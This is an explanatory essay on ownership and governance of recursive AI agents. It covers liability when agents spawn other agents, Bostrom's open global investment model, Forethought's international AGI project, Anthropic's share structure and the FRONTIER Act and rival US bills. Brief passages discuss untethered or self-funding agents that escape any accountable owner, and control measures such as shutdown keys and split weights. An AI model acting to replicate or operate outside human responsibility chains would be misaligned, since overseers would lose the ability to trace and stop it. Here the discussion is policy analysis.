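# Who should own highly capable AI agents: licences, public stakes, windfall claims and their tradeoffs

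## What it means to own an AI agent that can make more agents

An AI agent is a computer program that takes a general instruction, works out the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a payment account or a programming environment. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give the example of telling an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. An agent that could do that would be worth owning for the same reason as a shop or a rental flat, because it would bring in money without its owner's labour. If it could also start more agents and pay for them out of its earnings, it would be capital that adds to itself. Economists, lawyers and AI companies have begun to argue over who may own such capital, on what terms, and who should receive the income. Many of them want these questions settled before such agents are common.

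The word "own" covers several things at once, and the proposals differ largely in which of these they would move, and to whom.

### The parts of ownership

Lawyers commonly treat ownership as a bundle of separate rights and duties. A control right is the power to decide what an asset does, including whether to stop it. An income right is the claim to what the asset earns after its costs. A transfer right lets the holder sell the asset, give it away or pledge it for a loan. Liability is the duty to pay when the asset does harm. This duty usually comes with the rights, but an owner who could shed it and keep the rights would have good reason to do so.

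One person usually holds all the ownership rights to a family car. Ownership of AI capital is more scattered because there are four things to own: model weights, hardware, running agents and shares. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights file and enough computers can run the model. The hardware is the chips and the data centres around them. A running agent consists of weights loaded onto chips, together with an instruction, a memory of the job so far, passwords and permissions, and a budget. Shares are stakes in a company that holds any of the other three.

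| | Control | Income | Transfer | Liability for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run, alter, withhold or delete the model | Fees from users and licensees | Sell, license or publish the file | Claims that the model was defective |
| Hardware | Switch machines off; choose whose work they run | Rent for computing time | Sell or lease, like other equipment | Mostly towards customers, for outages and security failures |
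| Running agent | Give instructions, set limits, end the job | What the work earns, less the cost of running it | Hand over the account and its records, if the provider's terms allow | Claims over what the agent did on the holder's behalf |
| Shares | Vote on directors and major decisions | Dividends and any rise in the share price | Sell to another investor | Normally no more than the money invested |

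A model's weights are unusual property because copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. A company that publishes its weights, or has them stolen, keeps its own copy but can no longer stop other people from running the model.

The running agent differs from the other items in the table because most businesses that "have" agents own none of the underlying components and have only a contract. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) separates two roles that everyday speech conflates. The owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down. The principal holds the mandate, meaning the authority under which the agent acts on someone's behalf, and can revoke it. A vendor may be the owner while a customer is the principal. Ferreira holds the principal responsible for the agent's behaviour while the mandate lasts, and the current owner responsible when there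 is no mandate.

Shareholders have less direct control. They can replace a board, but only slowly, and none of them can stop an agent at short notice. An owner's control can also lapse while they keep legal title. The Institute for Autonomous Companies' *Who Owns an Autonomous Company?* compares a founder who sets up an AI-run company and never touches it again to someone who plants a seed and walks away.

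### One job and three companies

Suppose an insurance broker has a backlog of claims. It rents an agent from a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. The developer runs its models on chips owned by a data-centre company. The broker's manager tells the agent to clear the backlog by Friday and spend no more than $3,000. The agent divides the files and starts forty more agents.

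Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. The list price in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) is $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. If each of the forty agents reads five million tokens and writes half a million, each costs $40 for reading and $20 for writing, and all forty cost $2,400. The broker's clients pay $10,000 for the work, so the broker keeps $7,600 before its other expenses.

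The broker can stop the work by cancelling the job, the developer by closing the account and the data-centre company by cutting the power. But only the broker chooses what the agents work on, and only the developer can change how the model behaves in general. The broker can't sell the agents, even if it sells its whole business. The developer receives the $2,400 and pays the data-centre company out of it, and the developer's shareholders have a claim on whatever is left after its other costs.

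Suppose the twenty-third agent rejects a batch of valid claims. The manager did not start that agent and may not know it existed. The developer never saw the files. Song (2026), in *AI and Productive Relations 3*, lists developers, deployers, owners, users and tool providers among the parties who might share the liability, but does not settle how to divide it.

The capital share is the part of total income that goes to the owners of assets rather than to workers. If clerks had done the same job for $6,000 in wages, the owners would have kept $4,000 of the $10,000, a capital share of 40%. With agents, the share is close to 100%, because the only wages are those that the developer and the data-centre company pay their own staff. Economists measure the same ratio for whole countries.

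Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep an asset in its present use. If the data-centre company would leave its chips on this work for $700 and receives $1,000, $300 of that is rent. Income from weights is harder to classify. Once the weights exist, the developer will keep renting them out for anything above the running cost, so nearly the whole margin looks like rent. But nobody would have paid to train them without expecting that margin. How much of it counts as rent therefore depends on whether it is assessed before or after training, which makes it hard to tax only rent.

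### How far agents are recursive in late 2026

A recursive agent is an AI agent that can create, improve, or pay for and direct further AI agents. An agent needs only one of these abilities to qualify, and agents on sale in 2026 easily meet part of the definition. *Claude Code Swarms* (2026) describes how, since February, a lead agent in Anthropic's programming tool has been able to hand work to several others that run in parallel. By June, according to the software vendor Arcade, one agent running the model Fable 5 could start several layers of subagents.

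Agent teams have grown quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents had written in 11 days under one researcher's direction. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a repeat by 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, without a researcher directing them. It took 28.7 hours and used a third of the original's roughly 6 billion output tokens. At the list price above, an outside customer would pay about $80,000 for that output. The lead's job was to split up the proof and assign the parts, but it did not create the helpers or pay for them. Anthropic's staff had set the number of agents and their roles, supplied 47 lemmas from the earlier proof, and provided the computers.

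Improvement is harder to measure. Anthropic tried to measure it in a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August and collaborated on more than 90%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

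IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the result on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human involvement; at AL4 the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. No category had reached AL5. Claude's share had been under 1% in February, so the rise is startling, even allowing for possible bias in having Claude models assess Claude's work. The figure also doesn't show whether Claude led the tasks that matter most to the next model.

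Outside evidence supports this, though estimates vary widely. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October. According to Lorica's summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give a pace between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old one. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Globaia's summary says that the speedup comes mainly from AI helping human researchers and that AI cannot yet make major contributions on its own to the most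 important parts of training, although researchers spoke of "signs of life". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "We are not there yet" of "recursive self-improvement", a phrase it reserves for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy.

Agents' ability to pay for their own operation is the least developed part. The broker's forty agents spent the broker's money, within the broker's limit. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) examines systems that could earn enough to sustain and extend their own operation without people, and treats them as a near-term possibility. For now, agents routinely start and direct other agents and do much to help improve the next model, but someone else generally pays for this work.

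### Why recursion matters to an owner

A surveying firm that wants to double its output has to find, train and keep more surveyors, and pay them a large part of what they bring in. The broker's $7,600 would buy another 126 agents within the hour, at $60 each. The holder of the income right can use this month's income to add capacity for next month without sharing it with new employees. This is why so many of the proposals treat the compounding of AI wealth as a danger in itself.

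The broker will still run into limits. It needs more claims for the agents to process. If its profits are obvious, rivals will rent the same agents and undercut it, or the developer will raise the price. When agents can multiply freely, the money tends to go to the owners of whatever is still scarce, which for now means chips and the best model weights.

Agents may also let one owner's operation grow larger than an ordinary firm. Hadfield and Koh argue that the limits on an ordinary firm's growth seem to come from people, who communicate slowly, mostly dislike work, and need supervision. Agents exchange information almost instantly, and a firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all the others, so its costs may fall as it expands. The evidence so far only partly supports this. Martin reports that in early attempts at the Fermat proof, agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating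 effectively. A platform that recorded which pieces remained unproved solved the problem. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, but have trouble when they meet as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Engineers seem to be reducing these coordination problems quickly, since a run of 1,000 agents followed one of dozens within two months.

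Liability gets harder to assign as agents multiply. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people responsible for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and a principal ordinarily answers only for acts within the authority that the agent had or appeared to have. An order to make $1 million is hard to judge by either test, because nobody can list in advance what it authorises. When the agent gives part of the job to another agent it created, the person who gave the order is one step further from the act, and the party that assigned the subtask is itself a program. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, observes that property law has relied on tracing things back to someone, which is harder when software can replicate and trade by itself. In the extreme case, nobody can trace an agent's actions to an accountable person or institution. Marginal Revolution's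 *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) calls such agents "untethered". *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes one remedy, the A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI runs.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that every agent created by another agent act under authority derived from one responsible legal person. Terms set before any copying begins would state whether an agent may replicate at all, for what purpose, how many times, through how many layers of delegation, and on which models and machines. They would be set in advance because agents replicate too fast for anyone to decide case by case. An agent could not approve the acts of its own copies, since that would return the decision to the group under scrutiny. The scheme's weakness is that a copy made outside the structure is outside every chain of responsibility, and those are the copies a court would most want to trace.

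### Rules in advance and taxes afterwards

A limit on replication takes effect before anyone knows who will grow rich or what will go wrong. Governments more often wait to see who has profited, then tax them. The two approaches can look alike on paper. For example, a government that wants a tenth of a developer's gains can take a tenth of the shares now or tax the profits at 10% in ten years' time.

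Shares would give the public part of the company's value even in years without a profit, and perhaps votes. Investors would know about the stake before they put money in, and some would stay away if it were too large. A windfall tax needs no forecast, because parliament can fit it to the profits that actually appear. But parliament can also repeal it, and by the time the profits appear the company may be rich enough to press for repeal or may have moved its income abroad. A surprise tax on the margin earned on an existing model cannot undo the training, but developers will expect another such tax when they decide whether to train the next model.

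Some rules, such as licences, have no equivalent in tax. A licence is official permission to do or own something that would otherwise be unlawful, so it governs who may control an agent, whereas a tax only transfers income. Other proposals fall between licences and taxes, such as a windfall claim, which is an agreement made early that pays out only if profits become extraordinarily large.

Every proposal addresses at least one of three questions: who may own such agents, under what constraints, and for whose benefit. Ownership could be open to any investor, or limited to licensed companies, one state, several states together, or perhaps the agents themselves. The constraints could cover what the agents are used for, how many copies may exist, who can switch them off, and who pays for harm. The beneficiaries could be shareholders, citizens of the developer's country, or everyone. Answering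 one question does not settle the others. For example, a state could own an AI company outright and spend the profits on a small circle of favourites, while a private company could owe most of its profits to the public.

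## Private companies open to all investors, or a state or international project

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that private companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, under government rules and with their shares on sale worldwide. He calls this open global investment (OGI) and thinks the present industry is already fairly close to it.

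The main alternatives put one or more governments in charge. They are named after the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb; CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states run together; and Intelsat, a satellite network that governments owned jointly.

### How open global investment would work

Bostrom's model has five parts. People, funds and governments in many countries would hold shares. Companies and states would make it harder to expropriate a company, meaning to seize its property or most of its value. The companies would adopt stronger internal governance than an ordinary large firm, for instance a board that meets more often and has its own staff to inspect the work. The host government would set rules for responsible development or form a partnership with the company. States could add international agreements where they want them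 and can reach them.

The model has two versions. In OGI-N, several companies compete, roughly as they do now. In OGI-1, a single company leads, and the host state helps it with subsidies, limits on rivals' access to chips, and a promise not to enforce antitrust law when it buys competitors. The state could also refuse to license any other company. With no rival close behind, the leader in OGI-1 could pause to test a dangerous system without losing its lead. In OGI-N, companies would compete on price, so customers would keep more of the gain, and no single board would hold as much power. Bostrom does not choose between the versions because the choice depends on whether AGI is mainly a useful technology or mainly a hazard.

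Shares could come in classes. In Bostrom's illustration, every share earns the same profit, but a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share a thousand. Anyone could buy Class A shares. The other classes might go only to citizens of countries that accept a responsible AI framework, with some Class C shares reserved for founders. A company open to all investors could therefore still be controlled by a few people. If it issued 900 million Class A shares and one million Class C shares, the Class C holders would own about 0.1% of the company and outvote everyone else. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely held.

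Much of the paper concerns expropriation, because nobody will pay for a stake that a government is likely to take once it becomes valuable. Leaders could pledge not to nationalise the company or single it out for punitive taxes, and write the pledge into law or treaties. The company could hold some patents and model weights through overseas subsidiaries and spread its data centres across several countries. It could also give foreign governments a technical veto. For example, nine countries could each hold a cryptographic key, and the American data centres would keep running only while at least four of them regularly sent a signed message. It would take six countries to stop the data centres, by withholding their messages until their investors got their rights back.

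Moving assets abroad protects hardware better than it protects weights. A state that seizes one data centre gets only the chips inside it, but it gets the whole model if the centre holds a complete copy of the weights. Moving weights abroad would therefore protect them only if no full copy stayed in the host country, which would be awkward for a company that has to run the model there.

The more promising protection is political. If pension funds, wealthy families and politicians in many countries own part of the company, they all lose money when somebody seizes it. Multinational firms already do something like this when they take on prominent local families as partners before building in a country with unreliable courts.

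### Why Bostrom thinks it fairer and quicker

A national AI project could distribute ownership more unequally than private companies open to all investors. Bostrom points out that Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so an American national project would exclude the other 95.8% from ownership. He compares the two arrangements by the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and close to 1 when one person holds everything. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 minus 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom puts the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

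The difference is real but small, and both distributions are very unequal. The lower figure is also Bostrom's estimate, adjusted from figures for total wealth. Bostrom then argues that taxes on company profits would widen the gap, since governments would spend the revenue on large numbers of people. But a national project could also share its income abroad, and 0.96 is the figure for a project that shares none.

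Speed is a stronger argument for private companies open to all investors. Companies, stock exchanges and courts that enforce shareholders' rights already exist, and the people who now run AI companies would resist this model less than one that displaced them. Private investors would supply most of the money. An international project needs a treaty, which could take years, and the new organisation would then have to learn to run a laboratory. A CERN for AGI would also need more secrecy than CERN did, and Bostrom doubts that it could keep secrets with staff from all over the world, some of whom might have diplomatic protection.

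Rival states would still want their own AGI under any of these arrangements. Bostrom claims only that a country whose citizens and officials own shares in the leading company has somewhat less reason to race against or sabotage it.

A very fast transition would also be difficult for OGI, because regulators write rules slowly. Bostrom accepts that it would need an unusually close link between company and state, with regular top-level meetings or officials working inside the firm. The company would then increasingly resemble a national project as the stakes rose. Bostrom intends OGI only for the period before full superintelligence and expects people to need a different arrangement afterwards.

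### The case for a public owner

The best argument for a single national project is that a government that owned the only frontier developer could halt training for six months without persuading investors or worrying that a domestic rival would catch up. It could also pool the chips now divided among companies and guard the weights as it guards nuclear secrets. Voters, rather than shareholders, would have the final say over the people in charge. A national project would also be simpler to run than an international one, and fewer people would have access to its secrets.

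All of this depends on the government remaining accountable. Bostrom notes that only a few leaders in Congress knew of the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman, Roosevelt's vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt died. A state whose AI could do the work of police, analysts and soldiers would also need fewer people's consent, so it might abuse its power more easily than past governments could.

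A government could instead own one developer and leave the others in private hands. The public developer could be useful even if private companies stayed ahead of it. Officials would learn directly what frontier models cost and what they can do, instead of relying largely on the companies for that information. The developer could also work on problems that matter to hospitals or schools but bring in little profit, and the government would have another supplier if a private company refused its terms.

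A public developer's main weakness would be its lack of money compared with private companies. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81.3 billion in one share offering, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates that the company has committed roughly $800 billion to buying computing power. A public developer with a tenth of that could still provide services and help keep prices down, but it could not slow the private companies, so it would do little for people who mainly fear a race.

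An international project would give other countries a formal say and prevent any single government from controlling the result, which neither an American company nor an American agency could do. Bostrom grants that a CERN for AGI would probably be fairer than a national project and more acceptable to the great powers. But a joint laboratory would not stop anyone from running another one elsewhere, so it would slow the race only if its members also agreed to give up their own projects.

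### Forethought's Intelsat for AGI

Intelsat is in some ways a better model than CERN because it was partly a business. Its member countries held shares, earned a return, and voted roughly in proportion to their investment and use of the network. The United States dominated it at first and less so later. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this arrangement in unusual detail. The research group calls the note work in progress and says many of the specifics are surely wrong. It tentatively favours a project led by democracies over regulated private companies, an American project, or one under the United Nations.

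Nine countries would found the project. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose companies supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but would not be a founder, to improve the chance that China joins later. China would not be a founder either, because Forethought assumes the United States would refuse to include it.

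The project would own the models and contract the work out to companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 computing operations in total unless the project approved and could verify that the model would not be able to automate much of AI research. The limit could change as developers learned to get more from each chip. Forethought wants a monopoly mainly so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments. It accepts that the larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the extra control is worth it.

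Equity would determine votes, although only countries could vote. The United States would hold 52%, the eight other founders 15% between them, and countries that respect the limit on training 10%. Later members, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Ordinary matters would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions include which company gets the contract, when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights, and what values to train into it. The values would have to rule out loyalty to any one country or person.

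The two-thirds rule protects other countries less than it first appears to. If every share counts towards the total, the United States and the eight other founders together have 67% of the votes, so Washington would need nearly every ally, or support from later members. But if companies buy all of the last 23% and the project counts only shares that carry votes, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, and could reach two thirds alone. The requirement for six founders would still restrain it. Forethought includes that requirement in its main proposal but not in the draft treaty, where two thirds of the votes is enough. A negotiator for Canada or Japan would want the treaty to include it.

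Physical safeguards would support the votes. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that can shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed. If engineers can make this work, it would protect against copying better than scattering complete copies abroad. But a model has to be decrypted to run, and whoever controls the machines running it might copy it then. A founder could also threaten to use the shutdown switches in an unrelated dispute.

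Countries that stay outside the project but respect the training limit would be "in good standing". They would get cheap, restricted access to the models, trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of the 10% stake. The project would divide half of that stake equally among countries and half by population. If the project were worth $10 trillion and about 190 countries qualified, each country would get about $2.6 billion from the first half. That is $2,600 per person in a country of one million people and less than $2 per person in India. The second half would come to about $60 per person in every country. Countries that break the limit would lose all of these benefits, and members would stop trading with them in anything related to AI.

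Forethought suggests that the United States might accept constraints, even though its companies are ahead, in return for shared costs, foreign talent and secure supplies of chips. It also lists threats that other countries could make. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, or allies could close their markets and build a rival project. Forethought admits that many of these moves look far-fetched today, and expects them to become plausible only if governments come to believe that AGI is close. By then there may be little time left to write a treaty, which is the main reason both to work out the details early and to doubt that the project will exist when it is needed.

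### What each model gives to whom

| | Who can buy in | Who votes | Who can stop it | What countries outside it get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Anyone with savings and access to a market, including states and funds | Shareholders, according to share class | The company's board; the host state; perhaps a group of foreign states with keys | A chance to buy shares, and products unless the host blocks exports |
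| One national project | Nobody | Citizens, through elections | The national government | Whatever the government chooses to sell or give |
| Public developer beside private ones | Investors, in the private companies only | The government in its own developer, shareholders in the others | The government, directly or by regulation | Products, shares in the private companies, and anything the public developer gives away |
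| CERN for AGI | Member governments | Member governments | Members, under their own voting rules | Whatever the treaty grants |
| Forethought's Intelsat for AGI | Governments, companies and individuals | Countries only, by equity | Founders, with the switches; just over a third of the votes, or four of the nine founders, by refusing to approve deployment | Equity, access and trade if in good standing; otherwise no AI-related trade |

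A farmer in Malawi does best, in principle, under the last arrangement, because it gives every law-abiding country a stake without asking for money. A middle-class saver in Brazil may do better under OGI, which lets individuals buy as much as they can afford. The fourth column matters most to a government that worries more about power than income. OGI gives such a government a veto only if the host accepts foreign keys, and the host has little reason to accept them while it is ahead.

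### Money, seizure and profit

The most obvious objection to OGI is that its shares go to people who already have money. The richest 1% own almost half the world's wealth, and Bostrom concedes that each person in a poor country would have very little influence. The reply is that these people would own no part of an American national project, or of a company that sold shares only to selected investors. Under OGI, governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who cannot afford them, and taxes on profits would spread part of the gain.

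That is a fair answer to anyone who proposes nationalisation in the name of equality. It works less well against Forethought's plan, which reserves 10% for countries whether or not they pay. Under OGI, a company could do the same but would not have to, and a charity that buys shares on the market pays a price that already reflects the expected boom. Founders and early investors gain most, and some critics object to rewarding them for work that the critics believe endangers everyone. The model is compatible with heavy taxes on the largest fortunes, short of confiscation.

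Bostrom takes the danger of seizure seriously and thinks AGI companies may be more exposed to it than arms manufacturers. Lockheed Martin can count on support from politicians in every district where it has a factory. An AI company employs few people relative to its value, may be blamed for widespread job losses, and could make enormous profits that are visible to voters. The American government can already force companies to put its orders first, restrict foreign shareholders' votes and access to information, and block exports. With these powers, it could get most of the benefits of owning a company without buying any shares.

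The devices described above would make expropriation harder, but they can't rule it out. Congress can repeal its own laws, and no pledge binds the next president. Making the company immune to government action would also be unwise, because Bostrom relies on the same government to halt unsafe products. An order to suspend a model for a year might be sound regulation or the first step towards expropriation, and investors would have trouble telling which. OGI therefore needs a state that is strong enough to stop the company but won't seize it. That limits the number of countries that could host such a company, although Bostrom presents OGI as geographically neutral.

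Shareholders would also have reason to vote against delays that cost them money. Bostrom replies that governments can forbid harmful products, and that AGI would affect shareholders in so many ways that they should care about more than dividends. An investor whose pension, job and family's safety depend on how AGI turns out might well vote for caution. But Bostrom acknowledges that when there are several companies, a product that one declines to build is an opportunity for another. A single company could be cautious more easily, but having only one would concentrate power the most.

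A company can also change whom its directors answer to. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must legally weigh shareholders' money against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. OpenAI has had the same form since its restructuring. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) cites experts who say the form gives the company wide leeway to decide how to measure public benefit. In that report, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Musk offered far more than advisers thought the company was worth, so the directors could hardly refuse, whatever they thought of him. A public benefit corporation's directors would have more room to reject such an offer.

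### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The legal form helps only if the directors want to use it, so Anthropic also changed who picks the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security and no financial interest in the company. They hold special Class T shares, which exist to elect and remove directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) gives the original schedule, under which the Trust would choose one of five directors, then two, then three.

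The Trust has since gained the right to fill a majority of board seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) counted seven seats in early October 2026. The Trust was entitled to fill four but had left one empty, so the six sitting directors were split evenly between the Trust's choices and everyone else's. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

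In 2025, Bostrom described Anthropic as a private company whose shares large institutions from friendly countries could probably negotiate to buy. Anthropic then sold shares to the public, so ordinary investors can now own some of it too. It priced 980 million Class A shares at $83 each on 18 November, for trading on Nasdaq from the next day (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, the shares on sale came to a little over 5% of a company worth about $1.5 trillion.

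The listing also brought in a new controlling share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust keeps the right to choose a majority of the board, but a company owned by the seven co-founders receives a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. That share also elects the directors whom the Trust does not choose. It earns nothing, and new share issues cannot dilute it. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report, quotes the company's explanation that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

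Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". They could gain influence in two ways. If most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, the founders' share follows the split among Class A holders. The founders' share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the group for 90 days, but the Class T share has no end date.

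The Trust's power to restrain the founders is harder to judge. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the filing denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. These accounts can both be true if the Trust acts through the directors it chooses, since the trustees cannot halt anything themselves. Anthropic must warn the Trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and those directors could then vote against them.

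Employees receive another class of shares, which carries votes on a few matters, and Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can also override the Trust's trustees. On this reading, the founders will run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust will take over when they leave. Mowshowitz also thinks the trustees look more like a good general governance body than one built for AI safety. In October they were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty.

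Compared with Bostrom's model, Anthropic has opened up its profits much more than its control. It put about 5% of the company into a fund for public benefit, which resembles Bostrom's hope that charities would own a significant part. If the public's 49.9% of the votes were spread as widely as share ownership worldwide, and the founders held the rest, the Gini coefficient for votes would be 0.95 to 0.96, about the same as Bostrom's figure for an American national project. Despite the similar coefficients, some 340 million people would share the votes in that project, whereas seven people hold the majority at Anthropic.

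## Licensing those who own and run powerful AI

Seven founders hold the majority of votes at Anthropic, and no American law required them to show they were fit to hold them. If they had bought control of a small bank, they would have had to satisfy a regulator first. A government that leaves AI companies in private hands can still decide who may build or run a model and who may own the company, usually through licences.

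### Four permissions

People who argue over "licensing AI" often have different permissions in mind. A government could require any of these four without the others.

| Permission | What would be unlawful without it | What could trigger it | Who would apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| To train | Starting a large training run, or continuing one | Planned computing operations, or spending | The developer |
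| To release or run | Selling access, publishing weights, or using the model inside the company | Test results, or the number of agents running | The developer, and perhaps large customers |
| To hold computing power | Owning or renting chips above a set amount | A count of chips, or their total capacity | Data-centre companies and their largest tenants |
| To own | Holding shares or votes above a set size | A percentage of votes, or foreign nationality | Founders and investors |

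A licence to train takes effect earliest, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. A licence to release can rest on tests of the finished model, but it may come late for recursive agents. A developer could run thousands of them internally for months to improve the next model before applying to release anything, so it matters a good deal whether a scheme covers internal use. The insurance broker with forty rented agents would need none of these licences unless the government set a very low threshold for running agents.

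### What the current proposals would license

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that the government regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Any model above a threshold of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release, but only because of those risks and with safeguards against political favouritism. The testers could be a public agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights and report incidents promptly.

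This scheme mainly regulates models, with some duties for the companies that operate them. It has no test for owners. Amodei thinks the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that tougher rules may then be necessary, but he does not say what they would be.

The main AI bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as H.R. 9925. The bill covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need nearly four months to do that many, even running them nonstop.

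A developer's duties grow with its size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. Every covered developer must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit. Those above $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending must give an independent verification organisation continuing access to their records. That organisation judges whether, with the safeguards in place, the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

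The July bill would license only these verifiers. A developer could train and release a model without permission, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

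The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) regulates operators all the time and models in an emergency, but it has few rules about ownership and doesn't restrict who can buy a developer. It adds the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates to the developer's own, so that a large company can't avoid the higher tiers by working through a small subsidiary. It also forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other.

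By December, the July bill faced competing proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised version, which does not carry Obernolte's name, with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is a full release licence. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Unlike the July bill, none of the three would override stronger state laws.

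The SAFE draft comes closest to requiring a licence to train. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or how much it puts into building its next model, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No other proposal here would so directly regulate agents that improve their successors. But most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, by which time a developer could have trained several generations of models.

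Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would give the government less power than Amodei's essay proposed. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the evaluators could certify themselves and would need no licence. To halt a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk on much the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, and the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators.

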